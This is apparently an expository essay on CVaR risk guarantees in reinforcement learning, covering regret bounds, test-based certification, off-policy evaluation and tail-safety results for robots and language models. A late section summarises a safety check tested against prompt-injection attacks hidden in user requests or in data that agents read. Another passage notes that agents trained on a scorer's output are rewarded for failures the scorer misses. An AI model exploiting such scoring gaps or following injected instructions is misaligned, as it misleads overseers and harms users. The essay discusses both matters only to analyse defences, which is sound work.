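A CVaR regret bound limits the total amount by which the policies used in training fall short of the best available policy. It does not guarantee a minimum CVaR for any of them. Anyone deploying the agent has to choose one policy and find out how bad its tail is. They can do this by testing it on fresh episodes, usually far fewer than the regret theorems require.

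### Low regret and a bad tail

If every available policy fails completely in at least 2% of episodes, all of them have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.01, so a learner has no regret even if it settles on a policy that always fails. If the best policy instead has a CVaR of 0.3, a policy within 0.1 of it may have a CVaR of only 0.2.

A regret bound also doesn't limit when the losses occur. A regret of 10,000 over a million episodes averages 0.01 per episode, but all of it could come from 10,000 episodes with policies whose gap to the best is 1. Optimistic learners tend to use their worst policies early, when they have the least data. If training uses real patients or roads, the bound gives no protection during those episodes.

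### Choosing one policy from the run

The last policy of the run has no special guarantee, since the learner may have been exploring then. If the average gap is 0.01, a policy drawn at random from the run has an expected gap of 0.01, and its gap exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 10%. These guarantees require keeping the drawn policy, because drawing a new one before every episode can lower the CVaR, as in the earlier mixture example.

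The returns from training don't help much in finding a better candidate, because the learner may have used each policy for only one episode. The user can instead draw six policies at random from the run, test each on fresh episodes, and keep the one with the highest estimated CVaR. Each policy has at least an even chance of a gap no larger than twice the average, so the chance that all six have larger gaps is at most 1/64. At α = 0.01, about 140,000 episodes per candidate are enough to estimate all six CVaRs within 0.1 of their true values and keep the whole procedure's failure probability below 5%. If the procedure succeeds, the chosen policy's gap is at most twice the average gap plus 0.2.

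The learner's own confidence bounds could make these tests unnecessary, but only if they cover the policy it plays. In CVaR-UCBVI, the low shortfall estimate V↓ gives an upper limit on the best achievable CVaR. Before the learner has any data, this limit is 1, even if the policy it plays always fails. Chen's analysis also bounds the CVaR gap of each episode's policy by e/α times the expected sum of two bonuses and a correction per step. The learner cannot compute this bound because the expectation depends on the environment's true transition probabilities, which it doesn't know.

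A computable version needs a high estimate of the shortfall for the policy itself. The learner can run the recursion for that policy with the estimated transition probabilities and add

√((S ln 2 + ln(SAHK/δ))/(2N))

at every step, where N is the number of tries of the action. This margin is wide enough for every possible list of next-state values between 0 and 1, including those of a policy chosen from the same data. Dividing the resulting shortfall by α and subtracting it from the starting budget gives a valid lower limit on the policy's CVaR. The limits hold for all episodes at once, so the learner can simply keep the policy with the highest one.

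When α is small, the agent must try an action many times before its margin becomes small. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a million episodes, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 15 million tries to shrink the margin until it lowers the limit by only 0.1, but the whole run has only 10 million steps.

A policy from CVaR-UCBVI also comes with a starting budget, and the agent must subtract each reward from it during deployment. An agent that cannot observe its rewards after training therefore cannot carry out the policy that the theorem covers. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that many practical methods learn policies that depend only on the current state because such policies are simpler.

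### Testing a frozen policy

Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, its returns on fresh episodes are independent samples from one distribution. The earlier argument with marked samples then gives a lower limit for any returns in [0, 1]. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true CVaR ≥ estimate − √(2 ln(2/δ)/(αn)) − ln(2/δ)/(αn).

The table shows how many episodes n this takes at 95% confidence. The last column is for a policy that returns 1 in every test episode. Its probability of returning less than 1 is then at most about 3/n, which lowers its CVaR by at most 3/(αn).

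| Tail fraction α | Margin of 0.1 | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.1, flawless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,100 | 31,000 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 81,000 | 310,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 810,000 | 3.1 million | 30,000 |

These numbers don't depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the training method. In the earlier example with 10 states and α = 0.01, the latest regret theorem guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 10¹⁵ episodes. The test cannot show whether a better policy exists, but a user who needs a CVaR of at least 0.8 may not need to know that.

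The choice of inequality affects how many runs are needed to certify a policy. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) certifies a policy for an agent that only partly observes its state. It estimates the CVaR of the cost at each step from n independent runs and, for costs with a range of 1, adds a margin of (1/α)√(ln(2T/δ)/(2n)), where T is the number of steps. Even with a single step, a margin of 0.1 at α = 0.01 requires 1.8 million runs, because α is outside the square root. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) studies cost limits during training and finds an effective sample size of αn for a CVaR limit.

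An evaluator who can start the agent in any state can do better than running whole episodes. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, proceed in three steps:

1. They try every state-action pair a few times and fit a rough model.
2. From the model, they compute how much each possible outcome of a pair would change the CVaR estimate.
3. They divide most of the remaining samples in proportion to the spread of these effects, and reserve some for every pair.

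In a test with ten equally visited pairs, the squared error was 16% to 22% of that from an equal split when only one pair affected the tail. When all ten mattered equally, the error was more than four times that from an equal split, because building the rough model used up samples and the model's errors misdirected the rest.

Bourigault and colleagues also applied the method to language models that review their own answers. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, the state was the model's latest answer and its confidence. Each run used one model call to answer the question and up to five more to review the answer. With two of the six models, the method did worse than an equal split because the first samples missed rare outcomes. For those two models, averaging the method's allocation with one based on how often the workflow visits each state reduced the squared error to less than a tenth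 of the equal split's. In six-call reviews of financial calculations by the model Phi-4-mini, this version's squared error was 29% to 64% of that of complete runs at the same cost.

These experiments sampled from recorded distributions of model responses. The method's theorem describes the error as the number of samples grows while the workflow stays fixed. It gives no confidence margin for a particular test, and it does not hold uniformly as failures become rarer.

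### When nobody can run the policy

Running a new treatment policy just to measure its worst outcomes may be unacceptable, so off-policy evaluation uses records from an older policy. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) weight each record by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the old one did (the importance weight). The weighted share of rewards at or below x estimates the new policy's distribution function, which gives CVaR and other risk measures. As with the DKW bound, an error of η in this function changes CVaR by up to η/α.

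In a multi-step problem, the weight w of an episode is the product of the ratios at all its steps. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error in the distribution function is of order √(E[w²]/n) for large n, and that no estimator can improve on this rate in general. The average squared weight, E[w²], can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose the new policy is deterministic and the old one chose the same action half the time at each of 10 steps. Only one recorded episode in 1,024 then matches the new policy at every step, so collecting the 81,000 matching episodes that the test at α = 0.01 requires takes about 83 million recorded episodes.

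A model of the environment can reduce this number. Huang and colleagues' doubly robust estimator predicts the return distribution with a model and uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors. If the model is right, the estimator can reach the lowest possible variance. But the records contain no data on the effects of actions the old policy never took, so a model's predictions of those effects are only guesses.

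Choosing among many policies with such estimates adds another risk, because the best-scoring policy may have scored well only because of a few lucky records. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) therefore ranks policies by a conservative estimate that accounts for the uncertainty in each policy's score.

### From CVaR to the probability of a bad outcome

A user may find it easier to judge the probability of a failure than a tail average. Let returns lie in [0, 1], let CVaR be at least c, and take a level x below c. The probability p of a return of x or less must be below α, because otherwise the entire worst α share would be at most x. Within that share, outcomes with total probability p are at most x and the others are at most 1. So αc ≤ px + (α − p), which gives

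P(X ≤ x) ≤ α(1 − c)/(1 − x).

If returns lie between 0 and 1, a CVaR of at least 0.9 at α = 0.01 means that the probability of a return of 0 is at most 0.1% and the probability of a return of 0.5 or less is at most 0.2%. The CVaR alone cannot give tighter limits, because a policy that returns 0 with probability 0.1% and 1 otherwise has a CVaR of exactly 0.9, as does a policy that returns 0.5 with probability 0.2% and 1 otherwise.

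The limit also holds when an agent switches randomly between policies. If every policy in the mixture has a CVaR above x, averaging their individual limits gives the same formula with their average CVaR in place of c, even though the CVaR of the mixture itself may be lower than that average.

A regret bound gives such a probability only if the best achievable CVaR is known. If the best CVaR is 0.95, a policy within 0.1 of it returns 0 in at most 0.15% of episodes, which is an average of at most 15 total failures over 10,000 deployed episodes. If the best CVaR is 0.3, the limits are 0.8% and 80 failures.

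### Failures much rarer than α

A policy that fails once in a million episodes, returning 0, and otherwise returns 1 has a CVaR of 0.9999 at α = 0.01. The failures lower CVaR by only 0.0001, far less than the margin of any realistic test. Estimating CVaR that accurately with the general formula would take about 74 billion episodes. Counting failures directly takes far fewer. If three million episodes contain no failures, the failure rate is at most one in a million with 95% confidence.

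CVaR also loses its special attention to severe outcomes at this scale. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if the return falls short of its maximum with probability below α, CVaR is just a rescaled mean. With a maximum of 1, the formula is

CVaR = 1 − (1 − E[X])/α.

The policy above, whose rare failure is catastrophic, therefore has exactly the same CVaR at α = 0.01 as a policy with a minor loss of 0.01 once in 10,000 episodes.

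A much smaller α distinguishes the two policies again. At α = 0.000001, the first has a CVaR of 0 and the second has a CVaR of 0.99, but a test with a margin of 0.1 then takes 810 million episodes.

The same shortage of examples affects training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that ordinary samples from a language model carry little information about rare bad outputs. Its method learns to generate such outputs more often, so the model gets more training on them. An evaluator could also search for failures this way, but would have to reweight the results to estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

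### What has to hold in deployment

The certificate applies only if the environment stays as it was during the test. CVaR allows for moderate changes because its dual form already raises the probability of bad episodes. If no episode becomes more than twice as likely, the new CVaR at α = 0.01 is at least the old CVaR at α = 0.005. But an attacker who can trigger a one-in-a-million failure at will raises its probability by a factor of a million, an increase too large for any practical choice of α to cover.

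By symmetry, the next episode's return is lower than all n test returns with probability at most 1/(n + 1). *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* applies this argument to samples from a simplified model. The bound on the probability then rises by the largest error in the model's distribution function, so with an error of 0.01 the bound stays above 1% however large n is.

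**Independent episodes.** Ten thousand test conversations that reuse 100 prompts are not 10,000 independent samples. If 1% of prompts always cause a failure, there is a 37% chance that the 100 include none of them, however many responses the tester draws for each. Failures in deployment may also coincide. An agent whose copies fail independently in 0.1% of episodes has the same CVaR as one whose copies all fail on the same one day in a thousand.

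**Bounded returns.** The formulas need a known worst return, which earlier examples set to 0. A designer can enforce this limit by clipping returns, but then every outcome beyond it counts the same, so if breaking a vase already scores 0, a house fire also scores 0.

A bound on CVaR covers a harm only if the reward reflects it. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of episodes, with a return of 0, and gets a return of 1 in the rest. At α = 0.05, its CVaR is 0.6. If the program that scores the episodes mistakes half of the failures for successes, the measured CVaR is 0.8. Running more test episodes makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Training on the same program's scores can make the error worse, because the agent is rewarded for failures that the program misses.

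**Few or structured states.** A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, which makes the tabular regret bounds too large to be useful. The theorems for large state spaces require a list of candidate models that includes the true one, or a similar condition on value functions. Nobody can check either condition for a language model. Testing a frozen policy doesn't require this assumption, but it does require the other four.

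### Robots and language models trained for the tail

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated robots to complete a task while keeping the safety cost of an episode below 25. They used five standard algorithms that limit the average cost, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes. On three navigation tasks, the safety cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. One algorithm had an average cost of 19, within the limit, but an average of 139 in the worst tenth.

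They then trained policies with a penalty on the predicted CVaR of the cost. The table shows the cost in the worst tenth of episodes for this method and for a standard method that limits the average cost.

| Task | Penalty on CVaR | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0 | 597 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 1.0 | 97 |
| Ant (walking on four legs) | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 358 | 475 |
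| PointButton1 (navigation) | 397 | 245 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | 204 | 76 |

The CVaR penalty was not essential for controlling the tail in the locomotion tasks. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, penalising the average cost with the same fixed weight also kept the tail within the limit. In navigation, no method kept the tail within the limit, even with almost no progress on the task. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control depends on whether a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and successful.

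None of the regret theorems covers these neural-network policies. The test bounds do apply to each frozen policy, but they are loose with only 100 episodes. HalfCheetah episodes have up to 1,000 steps, each with a cost of 0 or 1. If 100 episodes all have zero cost, they show with 95% confidence only that at most 3% of episodes are costly, so the average cost of the worst tenth could still be as high as about 300. Certifying the limit of 25 would take about 1,200 cost-free episodes.

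*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the tail fraction as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be. A second network predicts the threshold b for each prompt and tail fraction, and both networks follow the gradient of the threshold formula. Training used tail fractions from 0.1 to 0.9. Most results are for a model with 70 million parameters, with further tests on models of up to 8 billion.

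On a safety task, the score was the negative of a harmfulness rating from another model. The table gives the CVaR of this score at two tail fractions not used in training.

| Model | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fine-tuned for α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fine-tuned for α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable tail fraction | 8.54 | 9.19 |

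Training for a smaller tail fraction clearly improved the tail here without lowering the broader average at α = 0.8. Liu and colleagues caution that a learned cost model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. They also used a different language model as a judge and got broadly similar rankings.

Liu and colleagues take the CVaR over responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, which can hide a dangerous class of prompts. If 10% of prompts always lead to a score of 0 and the others to a score of 1, their objective is 0.9 at every α, but the CVaR over all conversations at α = 0.1 is 0. They prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the model no longer help. That point need not be close to the best CVaR, so the result is much weaker than a regret bound.

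*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a language model agent's actions as it works, without changing the model. Before the agent takes a step, such as calling a tool, the system samples several possible results and scores the risk of each. It averages the highest scores, with more weight on the worst, and compares that average with a risk budget shared by all steps. If the step is too risky, the agent must try another action, and after repeated failures it stops with a safe reply.

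They tested the system against attackers who hide instructions in the user's request (direct attacks) or in the data the agent reads (indirect attacks). The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four language models.

| Risk measure in the check | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Average of all sampled scores | 78.9% | 46.8% |
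| Highest scores, without the extra weights | 62.5% | 38.7% |
| Highest scores, more weight on the worst | 45.2% | 29.7% |

The third row is essentially CVaR. A check based on the average barely helped, because most sampled results of a dangerous step can look harmless. The full system did not reduce the agents' performance on ordinary tasks.

However, the budget does not guarantee a safe run. Pan and colleagues recommend averaging over roughly the worst 5% of results. Even with perfect estimates, a step that passes this check can have an almost 5% chance of exceeding the remaining budget. Over ten such steps, the chance of exceeding it at least once can reach about 40%. The attack success rates are averages over a fixed set of attacks, so they do not limit what a new attack could achieve.

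### The case for CVaR over the mean

A CVaR guarantee is strong because good ordinary behavior cannot offset rare disasters. Suppose a language model's harmless responses score 0.95 and its harmful ones score 0. A mean score of at least 0.9 allows up to 5.3% of responses to be harmful, while a CVaR of at least 0.9 at α = 0.01 allows only 0.053%.

A higher minimum mean could replace the CVaR requirement, but a small improvement in harmless responses can then offset a large increase in harmful ones. A minimum mean of 0.9495 gives the same limit of 0.053%, but only while harmless responses score exactly 0.95. If a new version of the model raises their score to 0.96, the same minimum mean allows 1.1% of responses to be harmful, about twenty times as many, while the CVaR requirement allows 0.063%.

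*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to guarantee with high probability that a fine-tuned model's expected harm stays below a limit. However high that probability is, the guarantee covers only the average harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole cost distribution with that of a reference model. If the new model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost, its CVaR is at least as good for every α. But the new model may still have a bad tail if the reference model has one.

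CVaR can also compare two systems on the same inputs. Let D be the new system's return minus the old one's. Since CVaR never exceeds the mean, a positive CVaR of D implies a better average return. It also implies a better tail, because the CVaR of a sum of returns is at least the sum of their CVaRs:

CVaR(new) ≥ CVaR(old) + CVaR(D).

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) uses this idea to select short programs written by a language model, such as ones that pack virtual machines onto servers. In three case studies, choosing programs by the CVaR of the differences gave a 46% to 62% larger improvement over the old program on the worst 5% of inputs than choosing by a percentile. In the packing task, this improvement was also 25% larger than when choosing by the mean. Such programs stay fixed after selection and usually take little compute to run, so the test bounds suit them well if the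 differences are bounded and the test inputs are fresh, independent samples of the real workload.
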